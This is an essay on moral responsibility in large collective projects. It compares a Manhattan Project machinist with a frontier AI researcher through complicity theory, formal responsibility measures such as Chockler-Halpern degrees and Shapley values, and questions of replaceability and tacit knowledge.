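Kutz's reason is that each airman had a "participatory intention", meaning he intended to do his part in a collective act. Pauer-Studer explains this in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* with Kutz's example of a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese, but each acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say "we did it". Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference that person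 made. Each airman would therefore be accountable whether 8,000 took part or eight.

The principle also limits how much an employee can excuse herself by pointing to a narrow job description. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who works on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot disown the project's purpose. An AI researcher who says she only cleans the training data is in a similar position if she knows what the data is for.

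The machinist is a harder case. He intended to contribute to the war effort, but secrecy may have kept him from knowing that he was helping to build an atomic bomb. Whether he did so intentionally depends on how we describe what he was doing. Pauer-Studer points out that we can't simply let participants choose the description, because people facing blame tend to prefer a flattering one. She also doubts Kutz's claim that someone like Miriam would be psychologically unable to keep up her disclaimer, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She proposes asking instead whether a person's account of their professional role is coherent, given the principles and purposes of the organization they work for.

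We can also hold the airmen accountable without giving up on causation. Neither gunman in Two Assassins makes a difference to whether the victim dies, but both cause the death. Each airman could likewise have helped cause the firestorm even if it would have happened without him. And causation seems indispensable when people share no project. If hundreds of trawlers empty a fishing ground, each crew may be working only for itself, and we can identify those involved only by asking whose fishing depleted the stock. Kutz treats such uncoordinated harms separately.

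Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, accepts that many accomplices are responsible simply because they helped to cause a harm, but thinks that some cases need another explanation. In one, hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin, and the fund receives far more than it needs, so a particular donation might never be spent. Bazargan-Forward argues that the donor is still liable for the murder because he authorized the organizer to act on his behalf. This argument might apply more easily to the investors who direct an AI company than to a machinist, who only took instructions from the project.

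### The cleaner and the commander

If participation is enough for accountability, however small the contribution, the Complicity Principle seems unable to distinguish a cleaner at the bombers' base from the commander who ordered the raid, since each intends to do his part. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, answers that everyone who participates is accountable in some form, but the form depends on the person's position and on who is holding them to account. The commander can therefore be treated more severely. But the principle does not specify how much more severely, and we would need to know that to compare a researcher with a machinist.

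Criminal law shows why the missing scale matters. In many legal systems, someone who knowingly helps with a crime is guilty of that crime, however trivial the help. Kaiserman cites American decisions under which a person can be guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while the thief empties a cash register, or of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller lunch. Judges can usually consider a minor role when sentencing, but in England murder carries a mandatory life sentence, even for an accomplice who did little. In one English survey, nearly 80% of people thought a murder charge was inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer. Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with separate crimes of contributing to a harm.

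Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, build a scale into their account of complicity. They make a helper's blameworthiness depend on four factors:

blameworthiness = *f*(badness of the wrong, responsibility for the contribution, size of the contribution, shared purpose)

The number of other helpers is not one of the four factors. The cleaner and the commander contribute to the same wrong, but the commander contributes far more and is more likely to share its purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, describes further distinctions that affect these factors. A contribution counts for more when it is closer to the harm in the causal chain, and it also matters whether the person could reverse it. The notes also distinguish people who make the plan from people who take it from others, and divide the second group into those who adopt it eagerly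 and those who merely comply.

Lepora and Goodin hold that a person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or joining in a common action. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, similarly widens Kutz's principle to cover knowing participation. An engineer who dislikes what her company is doing could therefore be complicit in it, though less blameworthy than a colleague who shares its aims.

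The formula would often rank a research lead above a data labeler, but it would rank a Los Alamos group leader above a machinist for the same reasons. It also applies only if someone else does something wrong. Building a frontier model may not be wrong, and Lepora and Goodin accept that even a complicit contribution can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

### Responsibility without fault

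In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers outcomes for which there may be no wrongdoer. He grants that when a group's result is just the sum of individual acts that are already good or bad, dividing the praise and blame may be hard in practice but is not puzzling in theory. He focuses instead on networks of people and programs whose interactions are harmless one by one but together do good or harm. For example, labelers might follow reasonable instructions, engineers might train a model on their ratings, and another company might use it to screen job applicants. The combined system could treat some applicants unfairly even though no step looked wrong to the person who took it.

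Floridi proposes assigning full moral responsibility, by default, to every agent in the network who was causally relevant to the result, whatever they intended, though there can be reasons to override this default in a particular case. He adapts the idea partly from strict liability, a legal rule that can hold people liable for harm without proof of fault, and partly from back propagation, a method that works backward through a network from its output.

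On Floridi's account, each agent starts with full responsibility whether the network contains ten agents or ten thousand, which is nearly the reverse of equal shares. The labeler and the research lead therefore start at the same level, so the account doesn't support the claim that one of them is more responsible. Because Floridi sets intention and fault aside, his kind of responsibility is closer to liability than to blameworthiness. Someone could accept that a labeler should help put things right without thinking that the labeler deserves any blame.

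### The machinist without the crowd

If responsibility is not divided among people, the number of people on the project never excused the machinist. We can't tell from "There were 125,000 of us" what he did, what he knew or whether he could have refused. Suppose two machinists cut identical parts for identical bombs, one in a project of a thousand people and the other in one of a hundred thousand. If their parts contributed equally and they knew equally little, none of the alternatives to equal shares gives a reason to excuse the second man more than the first.

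He may have other excuses. His causal contribution may have been small, which matters on Kaiserman's view and on Lepora and Goodin's, and he may not have known what he was making. Both are common in large workforces, because large projects tend to split work into narrow tasks, and this may be why size itself looks like an excuse. But a man on a team of twenty who did an equally narrow job in equal ignorance could offer the same excuses.

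A small contribution can still matter. Parfit imagines many people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among an equal number of wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, but together the pints relieve all the men's thirst. A machinist who did a tiny fraction of the work on the bomb could still have done something serious, because the bomb killed so many people.

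The popular contrast between the machinist and the researcher rests on the idea that being one of a crowd excuses him, and that she lacks this excuse because she has no crowd around her. If the crowd never excused him, any difference in their responsibility has to come from what each of them contributed, knew and could have changed.

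## Calculating one person's contribution to a joint result

To compare the researcher's contribution with the machinist's, we need a way to measure one person's part in a result that many people produced. The simplest test is whether the person was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different if they alone had acted differently. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) uses the example of a munitions factory to show a problem with this test. The factory employs 100 people but would run just as well with 99, so no worker is pivotal. Every worker would score zero, although together they made all the munitions.

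Finer measures exist, but they often give different numbers for the same person because they measure different things. The team figures in the examples below are invented, except those for the munitions factory.

### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far a person was from being pivotal. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this person did. If that number is N, the person's "degree of responsibility" is

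1 / (N + 1)

Someone whose act was not a cause of the outcome gets 0. The two computer scientists concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Suppose a committee of nine passes a motion by 5 votes to 4. Any one of the five could have reversed the result by switching sides, so N is 0 and each of them has a responsibility of 1. The four who voted against the motion have a responsibility of 0. If the vote is 9 to 0, four other people have to switch before any one voter could reverse the result, so N is 4 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/5.

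The same reasoning applies to a team with people to spare. If n specialists work on a task that needs only k of them, n − k have to drop out before any of the others becomes pivotal. Each specialist therefore gets

1 / (n − k + 1)

With ten specialists on a task that needs five, each gets 1/6. With 500 machinists on a task that needs 400, each gets 1/101. The machinists score lower because the shop has 100 people to spare, while the team of specialists has only five. If the task needed all 500 machinists, each would get 1. With exactly one person to spare, everyone gets 1/2, whether there are ten people or 500. Each worker at the munitions factory also gets 1/2.

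Headcount can still matter indirectly, because larger workforces may have more people to spare. If a team of ten and a workforce of 500 could each spare a fifth of their people, each person's degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the team and 1/101 in the workforce. This gives the claim about small teams some support, but an employer can remove the difference by training backups. Chockler and Halpern observe that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility. An AI company that hired a second person for every critical job would similarly lower each researcher's degree.

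The basic measure also ignores how much each person contributed. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition both should get 1, since the porch would have stood without either load. They suggest weighting each load by its size to reflect the intuition that the first person is more responsible. But the weighted formula still gives both people 1 here, and would give them different degrees only if either load alone could collapse the porch. If the porch could hold just 99 pounds, for example, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1. So even the weighted measure doesn't distinguish a research lead who did most of the work from an assistant who did a little, if the project needed both.

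### A substitute who has not started work

A machinist may have no spare colleague while a dozen men wait outside for his job. Whether those men lower his degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical changes we allow. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's degree of responsibility for the shattering is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle.

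Suzy gets 1 if we can suppose that, without her throw, Billy's rock would still not have hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived with no change except to her throw. But Billy's aim was perfect, so it may be unreasonable to suppose that he would have missed. If we rule that out, we also have to suppose that Billy never threw. That is one change besides Suzy's, so she gets 1/2.

We can treat the twelve waiting men in the same way. They did nothing while the machinist cut the part, and if we hold that fixed, his degree of responsibility is 1. If we instead assume that one of them would have stepped in, the part depends on the machinist only when all twelve are unavailable, so his degree of responsibility is 1/13.

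The later *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a version of the measure that counts the facts we hold fixed as well as those we change. It gives the same results for votes and for spare specialists, but holding twelve idle men fixed now counts as much as changing what they did, so the machinist gets 1/13 either way. The result still depends on how we set up the problem. If we replace the twelve separate facts with the single fact that nobody else filled the vacancy, he gets 1/2.

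It might help to consider only substitutes who were likely to appear. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the underlying definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical. But to apply it, we would need evidence about how easily an employer could have filled the job.

### When a team plan fails

Alechina and her colleagues developed their version to work out who is responsible when a plan fails. Suppose the calculation has to change or hold fixed k facts, and one person was in charge of m of the facts it has to change. That person's degree of responsibility is m/k.

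In one of their examples, one contractor has to lay cables for traffic signals, and a second has to do preparatory work beforehand and surface the road afterwards. The second contractor does neither job, so the first never gets the chance to lay the cables, and nobody can tell whether he would have. If he was willing, his degree is 0 and the second contractor's is 1. If he was unwilling, three jobs would have had to go differently, so his degree is 1/3 and the second contractor's is 2/3, because the second failed to do two of them.

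Having more people than needed can lower each person's degree of responsibility for a success without lowering it for a failure. Suppose an AI company has five safety reviewers, any one of whom can stop the release of a model. If all five object, each gets 1/5 for stopping it, because the other four would have stopped it anyway. If none objects, each gets 1 for the release, even though the other four also stayed silent, because any one of them could have prevented it.

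### Averaging over every order of joining

A different approach comes from game theory. We imagine that the people on a project join one at a time, and we look for the person whose arrival first makes the result possible. The Shapley value is what a person adds on average over every possible order of joining. For a result that either happens or doesn't, this comes to

(orders in which this person's arrival completes the result) / (all possible orders)

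Suppose a project needs one particular specialist and at least one of two workers. The three people can join in six orders. The specialist completes the result in the four orders where a worker joins first, so her value is 4/6, or 2/3. Each worker completes it only in the one order where the specialist joins first and he joins second, so his value is 1/6.

If the result needs the specialist and any one of m workers, the specialist completes it unless she joins first. She joins first with probability 1/(m + 1), so her value is m/(m + 1). A particular worker completes it only if she joins first and he joins second, so his value is 1/(m(m + 1)). With nine workers, her value is 9/10 and each worker's is 1/90.

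*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) argues for a measure based on the Shapley value because it counts every group that can change the outcome. In its example, players 1 and 3 can change an outcome together, and so can players 2 and 3. A measure like Chockler and Halpern's depends only on the smallest such group that each player belongs to, so all three get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. If any group containing one of the pairs succeeds, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to player 3 and 1/6 to each of the others, as it did for the specialist and her two workers.

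The two approaches disagree most sharply when everyone is necessary. If a project needs all 1,000 of its members, Chockler and Halpern give each of them a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have prevented the result. Each member's Shapley value is only 1/1,000, because the result becomes possible only when the last person joins, and each member is last in 1/1,000 of the possible orders. The first number is more useful for judging whether a member could have stopped the project by leaving, and the second for dividing credit if we have already decided to divide it.

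Among people with interchangeable roles, the Shapley value is just 1 divided by their number, however many of them the task needs. Each of the ten specialists gets 1/10 and each of the 500 machinists gets 1/500, as on the equal-shares view. So there is a case in which headcount alone decides the answer. Once roles differ, it matters much less than how many people can fill each role:

| Invented team | Specialist, by Chockler and Halpern | Specialist, by Shapley value | Each worker, by Chockler and Halpern | Each worker, by Shapley value |
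|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 specialist and 9 workers; the task needs any one worker | 1 | 0.90 | 1/9 | 1/90 |
| 1 specialist and 99 workers; the task needs any one worker | 1 | 0.99 | 1/99 | 1/9,900 |
| 2 specialists, either of whom will do, and 9 workers; the task needs any one worker | 1/2 | 0.41 | 1/9 | 2/99 |
| 1 specialist and 9 workers; the task needs all of them | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1/10 |

Adding 90 workers to the first team slightly raises the specialist's Shapley value, but adding a second specialist cuts it by more than half. When judging an AI researcher's contribution, it therefore usually helps more to know how many of her colleagues could do her job than how many colleagues she has. The same applies to the machinist, whose Shapley value could be as high as any scientist's if the work needed him and no other machinist could do it.

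Another reason for caution in comparing Shapley values between projects is that the values for one result always add up to 1. Figures of 1/300 on one project and 1/125,310 on another may therefore reflect only how many people shared each total. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* points out that the Shapley-based value compares the participants in a single situation, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree of responsibility to be comparable from one situation to another.

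### Kaiserman's measure

Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Causal Contribution* that causation doesn't come in degrees, but that one cause can contribute more than another to an effect. Beebee and Kaiserman compare this to two people writing a book together. Neither "authored" it more than the other, but one may have had most of the ideas.

On this account, a set of events causes an effect if the events were enough for it together and none of them was superfluous. How much each event contributed depends on how close it came to being enough by itself. For two causes, A and B, the formula is

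contribution of A = P(effect given A) / [P(effect given A) + P(effect given B)]

where each P is a probability in the circumstances. Beebee and Kaiserman apply this to a car crash that a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm caused together. The driver was so drunk that almost any distraction would have made him crash, and the rain was light. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and the rain 0.18. With a severe storm and a driver who had drunk only a little, the result could be the other way round.

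Scarcity affects this measure through the probability that each person joins. Suppose a project needed one specialist and one worker. There was a 10% chance that a specialist would join and a 90% chance that a worker would, and neither decision affected the other. Given only that the specialist joined, the project had a 90% chance of success. Given only that the worker joined, it had a 10% chance. The specialist therefore contributed 0.9 and the worker 0.1. If both had been equally likely to join, each would have contributed 0.5 for the same work.

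Beebee and Kaiserman consider what this sensitivity means for the ethics of war. Driving munitions to the front could contribute a lot to a threat in one situation and little in another. They conclude that degrees of contribution can't provide a neat moral line between different kinds of people, or even different kinds of activity. If they are right about soldiers and civilians, we shouldn't expect a general ranking of researchers above machinists either.

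Contributions to a single "causing" add up to 1, so if 1,000 equally important people were all necessary, each would contribute 1/1,000. But an effect can have several causings, as in Two Assassins, where each gunman contributes 1. At the munitions factory, any 99 of the 100 workers were enough, so an average member of a group of 99 contributes 1/99 to what that group caused. The same worker's contribution is 0 on the pivotal test, 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and 1/100 as a Shapley value.

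### Do these measures assume a fixed total?

Kaiserman criticized the pie fallacy in 2021 and accused Chockler and Halpern of committing it. They motivate their measure with the intuition that responsibility is more "diffuse" in a lopsided vote than in a close one. But they admit that it can also seem more diffuse in a 100–99 win than in a 1–0 win, although their measure assigns every winning voter a responsibility of 1 in both cases. Kaiserman infers that the intuition really comes from the number of other people who are responsible.

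He may be right about the intuition, but Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't divide a fixed total. The winning voters' degrees add up to 5 when the vote is 5 to 4, and to 9/5 when it is 9 to 0. A person's degree would also fall if the backup were a machine, which can't take a share of anyone's responsibility. The charge fits the Shapley value better, which does divide a fixed total. They mention that Halpern was working on a definition based on the Shapley value, to distinguish the 100–99 vote from the 1–0 vote.

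*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites some research evidence that their measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. But this supports the measure only as an account of the responsibility people assign, and those judgments may rest on the pie fallacy.

### Whether causation can supply the proportions

Bernstein (2017), in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, finds it plausible that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportional to their causal contribution. But she doubts that any leading theory of causation can measure that contribution, because the theories either have no degrees of contribution or give the wrong ones.

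Some theories treat causation as a transfer of something physical, such as energy. In one of Bernstein's cases, a scientist lifts a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the launch button. The scientist supplies far more energy, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch. A simple counterfactual theory can't rank the two because its only test is whether the launch would have happened without each act, which has a yes-or-no answer. Theories that use causal models, such as Chockler and Halpern's, can produce rankings that fit our moral judgments. Bernstein objects that they do this partly by building human norms and expectations into the model, so the rankings can't independently support those judgments.

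She also thinks there is no principled way to choose between judging contribution by whether an act was enough to produce the outcome and judging it by whether the outcome depended on the act. The two approaches rank the assassin cases in opposite orders, which is why Kaiserman's measure and Chockler and Halpern's give conflicting results.

Another of Bernstein's examples suggests that a calculation can sometimes do better than the theories of causation. Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each, but nobody pays, and he becomes homeless. Bernstein judges the friends who owed $500 more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's basic measure gives all four 1/2, because each could have saved Joe with the help of one other. The Shapley value is 1/3 for each friend who owed $500 and 1/6 for each who owed $300. This matches Bernstein's ranking, but only because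 of the size of the rent. If Joe had needed the full $1,600, all four payments would have been necessary and each friend's Shapley value would be 1/4.

Bernstein calls this dependence on outside circumstances "proportionality luck". If ten people donate to relieve a famine and five donations would have been enough, no donor controls how much their gift matters. A researcher's score could likewise fall because her employer hired a second specialist she never met.

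Some philosophers reject the idea that causal contribution comes in degrees. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, questions this idea, which underlies the common argument that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to attack. If causal contribution has no degrees, the premise that each person contributes more when fewer people are involved is false. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the idea by pointing out that everyday thought relies heavily on it, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution.

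### From a causal number to blame

Even an accurate measure of a person's causal contribution would leave out what they knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thought the bullet equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

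Suppose a machinist's degree of responsibility would be 1/101 if his parts were for an atomic bomb, and he thought there was one chance in 20 that they were. By the same method, his degree of blame would be 1/2,020. This can excuse people too easily, because someone who never considers a danger gets 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest that it may sometimes be better to use what the person should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented side effect.

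A person's degree of responsibility doesn't determine how much they owe either. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks had hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, each person's degree of responsibility would be 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame differs from blameworthiness because it takes no account of a person's duties. They also deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, and use President Truman to illustrate the difference. They have no doubt that he was partly responsible, and partly to blame in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they write that to decide whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible, we would also have to consider what else he could have done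 and what would have followed.

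## Could someone else have done the work?

Several ways of measuring a contribution give a different answer if a substitute was waiting, so we need to know whether there really was one. Replaceability means how easily and how soon someone else would have done the same work to the same standard. To judge it, we can ask four questions about a particular job at a particular time:

1. Who else could have done it?
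2. How soon could they have started and become useful?
3. How well would they have done it?
4. Would they have agreed to do it?

Someone with the right skills could have replaced a contributor only if they were also available in time and willing to do the work. A town may have three other surgeons who can perform an operation, but none of them can replace the one on duty if the patient will die before they can arrive. Willingness mattered less at Los Alamos than it does at an AI company, because the Army could assign soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, while an AI company has to persuade people to join.

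The answers also depend on whether we ask about one employer or the whole field. Suppose two AI companies have one post each, and three people could fill them. Ann would do 100 units of useful work a year, Ben 90 and Carl 70. Ann works for the first company, Ben for the second, and Carl outside the field. If Ann had turned her job down, the first company would have hired Ben, and the second would have replaced him with Carl. The first company would have lost 100 − 90 = 10 units, but the field would have lost (100 + 90) − (90 + 70) = 30. Her company can replace her more easily than the field can, because hiring Ben leaves a vacancy at the second company.

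Delay adds to the loss. If Ben could not start for three months, he would do only 67.5 units in the first year, and Ann's company would lose 32.5 units instead of 10.

### Skills that written instructions leave out

A substitute has to learn the job, and some of what an experienced person knows is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and cannot fully put in writing. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach a child to ride one.

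In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser developed at a North American laboratory. Other laboratories had written descriptions of it, and sometimes specific instructions from its designers, but they could not make their copies work until they had visits or other close contact with people who had already built one. The designers did not know exactly which of their steps were essential, so they could not have written a complete set of instructions.

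Collins (2001) later applied the idea to physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and noted that other studies had found tacit knowledge in biological procedures and veterinary surgery. The laser builders' experience shows that a skill that can't be learned from a document can still spread within a few visits. Someone who stays to train a successor is therefore much easier to replace than someone who leaves without doing so.

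MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, a later generation would to some extent have to reinvent the bomb. The study draws on the history of Los Alamos, the spread of the bomb to other countries, and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a version of it.

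The Los Alamos physicists began with a good understanding of nuclear reactions but badly underestimated how hard everything else would be. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. But the staff had to learn how to mold high explosive without cracks or bubbles, how to shape plutonium, and how to make dozens of charges go off at almost the same time.

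Some of the people who solved these problems were hard to replace. The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides, and the physicists at first treated this too mathematically. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, is said to have given them most of the simple intuitions they needed. But the laboratory also found substitutes in unexpected fields. To handle tiny samples of plutonium, it hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to working with small specimens.

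Later teams that started from an existing atomic bomb design still had to work some things out for themselves. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. The Soviet team set out to copy it but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain also started from the American design and had help from scientists who had been at Los Alamos. More than twenty had worked there, but none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

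| Program | Work began | First test | Years taken | Contact with earlier designers | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

These dates, from MacKenzie, fit the idea that written knowledge was not enough, but they do not prove it. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain had the most personal contact with the original designers but took longer than the Soviet Union, partly because it had fewer resources and other government organizations were reluctant to release skilled staff.

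Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to a fair test. It could use the country's existing stock of nuclear material, and its cleared staff had access to the data from Los Alamos. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed, and the first did not bring down its test tower. But Livermore chose to try a new design instead of copying a proven one, so missing skills cannot fully explain its failures.

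The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed described a very small profession. One put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew, but gave up. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they relied on experience. But the minority who favored a ban agreed with them on this point.

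A group can be very hard to replace even if each of its members is not. MacKenzie describes designers' judgment as partly communal, because senior designers pass it on to younger ones and colleagues review every design before it goes into production. A country that lost all fifty of its designers at once might need many years to recover, but if it lost only one, the other 49 would still share much of what that person knew.

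How hard a group is to replace also depends on the standard its successors must meet. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. The years of training matter most for sophisticated weapons with little room for error.

### Were machinists scarce?

The shortage that led Los Alamos to use special recruiting teams suggests that a machinist may have been hard to replace, which would weaken the contrast with the AI researcher.

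Yet the teams filled all 190 posts within a month, so a high-priority wartime project could replace one machinist fairly quickly, even though the trade was short of people. As in the example of Ann and Ben, much of the loss would have fallen on the factory the new man left.

Even if we know how long it took to find a machinist, we don't know how long he needed to become good at this particular work. One of the weapons designers pointed out that theory describes perfect spheres, while a real part always has small wobbles on its surface. MacKenzie calls the machinists' skill crucial, and adds that computer-controlled machine tools did not entirely remove the need for it. That evidence comes from the 1980s, but the machinists at wartime Los Alamos had no such tools, so they probably depended on skill at least as much.

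Other production workers had tacit knowledge too. In the British program, the women who assembled the bomb's detonation circuits had to practice and perfect newly invented techniques. For a later American warhead, workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding it to another metal. The laboratory tried several instruments for checking the surface, but none was as good as a person watching for the moment it turned from shiny to slightly hazy.

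The answer differs from one machinist to another. A man who made thousands of identical parts in a large plant was probably easy to replace, while one who had spent a year making unusual parts for the same group of physicists might have taken months to replace. Almost any substitute would have accepted either job, since a man who did not know what the parts were for had no moral reason to refuse.

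### How scarce are frontier AI researchers?

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, published in early 2025, the investor Roy Bahat recalls an accomplished AI technologist, whom he does not name, telling him that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat does not say when he heard this or how the technologist arrived at the figure. He adds that the number has grown since, as more people have taken up AI research and companies have released open models, but he believes very few people can push the frontier further.

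The remark is also ambiguous. It might mean that 100 people could each lead such a project, or that 100 people each know some essential part of it. Perhaps no one knows how to do everything a frontier model requires, just as no one in the British team knew every step in making a bomb.

Bahat gives two reasons for the shortage. The work often requires doctoral-level training, which takes years, and it involves managing groups of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which few people have ever done. At an ordinary technology company, he writes, thousands of people or more could fill most roles. He reports that standout AI researchers receive $5 million or more a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was describing a competitor's offers, so the figure calls for some caution.

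The effect of such people leaving is less clear. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that, with turnover among technical leaders, every frontier organization is absorbing new talent while losing significant operational understanding.

 

A company that loses staff may recover much of what it lost by hiring from its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers advice organization, describes two groups of departures from OpenAI that had very different results. In 2021, seven employees left to start Anthropic. By the summer of 2024, the guide listed both companies among the four leaders, so OpenAI's work had continued and a second company could now do it too. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on safety, resigned over what they called a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

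OpenAI might have found new people for the safety team if it had wanted to, so the episode is weak evidence of how scarce such people were. But it shows that "someone else will do it" is a safer prediction when an employer badly wants the work done. A company will usually refill a post that helps build its next model but may not refill one that slows the model down.

### How the know-how spreads

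When scarce researchers change jobs, they take their skills with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which a company gains know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have more of it. Knowledge of how to build the TEA laser spread through visits in much the same way, except that an AI company can hire the visitor permanently.

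Contracts do little to prevent this. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information, but they do not stop people from using their general skill and experience in a new job. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) suggests that the shortage of experienced people may make it even more valuable to hire from companies that have invested heavily in AI. If so, the shortage leads rivals to hire the people who spread the know-how, which helps to end the shortage.

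Published methods and open models help other teams catch up without hiring anyone. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Taken at face value, this means the public would have had a comparable model within months even if the leading company had never built its latest one.

That may exaggerate how replaceable the leader is, because the followers did not work in isolation. MacKenzie notes that later teams can learn from an earlier success how hard a task is, even if they learn nothing about how to do it. The Soviet Union had only a modest bomb project until 1945, but made it a top priority after the American bombs showed that the task was feasible. A team that knows an ability is within reach can also commit money to it with more confidence. Without the leader's example,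 the followers might have needed much longer than four months.

The estimate also compares models rather than people, so it does not show how long a company would need to replace a particular research lead, or whether the next team would test its model as carefully. It does suggest that a researcher's absence is more likely to change when a model appears, and who controls it, than whether anyone ever builds one like it.

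### When an AI system does part of the research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This figure is only a rough guide, because Anthropic made the ratings itself and people could reasonably disagree about what it takes to lead a piece of research. If the figure is even roughly right, Claude's work has two opposite effects on how replaceable each contributor is.

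Suppose 100 researchers direct a company's work, and automation allows 50 to direct the same amount. Each of the 50 now directs twice as much. If they supply judgment that the AI system lacks, losing one of them hurts the company more than before. But if the system supplies most of the judgment, a newcomer might take over from any of them within a week.

Nuclear weapons design is an example of the first possibility. Automation removed the jobs that were easiest to fill and left the ones that took ten years to learn. During the Manhattan Project, a group of women at Los Alamos did the calculations for implosion on mechanical calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. Digital computers later took over this work, and by the 1980s design programs had up to a million lines of code. Designers still had to judge when to trust the programs, and only a few dozen people could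 do that well.

AI research might not follow the same course, since an AI system can take on some of the judgment as well as the arithmetic. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites work by Collins and Thorne, who argue that experts tell serious work from noise using knowledge they build up by talking to one another in closed groups, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. While that remains true, which may not be for long, a researcher who belongs to such a group would be hard to replace.

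Automation can also reduce the supply of future experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes how people acquire tacit knowledge by working with someone more experienced, and how experts' limited time slows its spread. Junior staff's labor is part of what experts get in return for this training. If an AI system does the junior work more cheaply, experts have less reason to take on trainees, and the remaining experts could become harder to replace every year.

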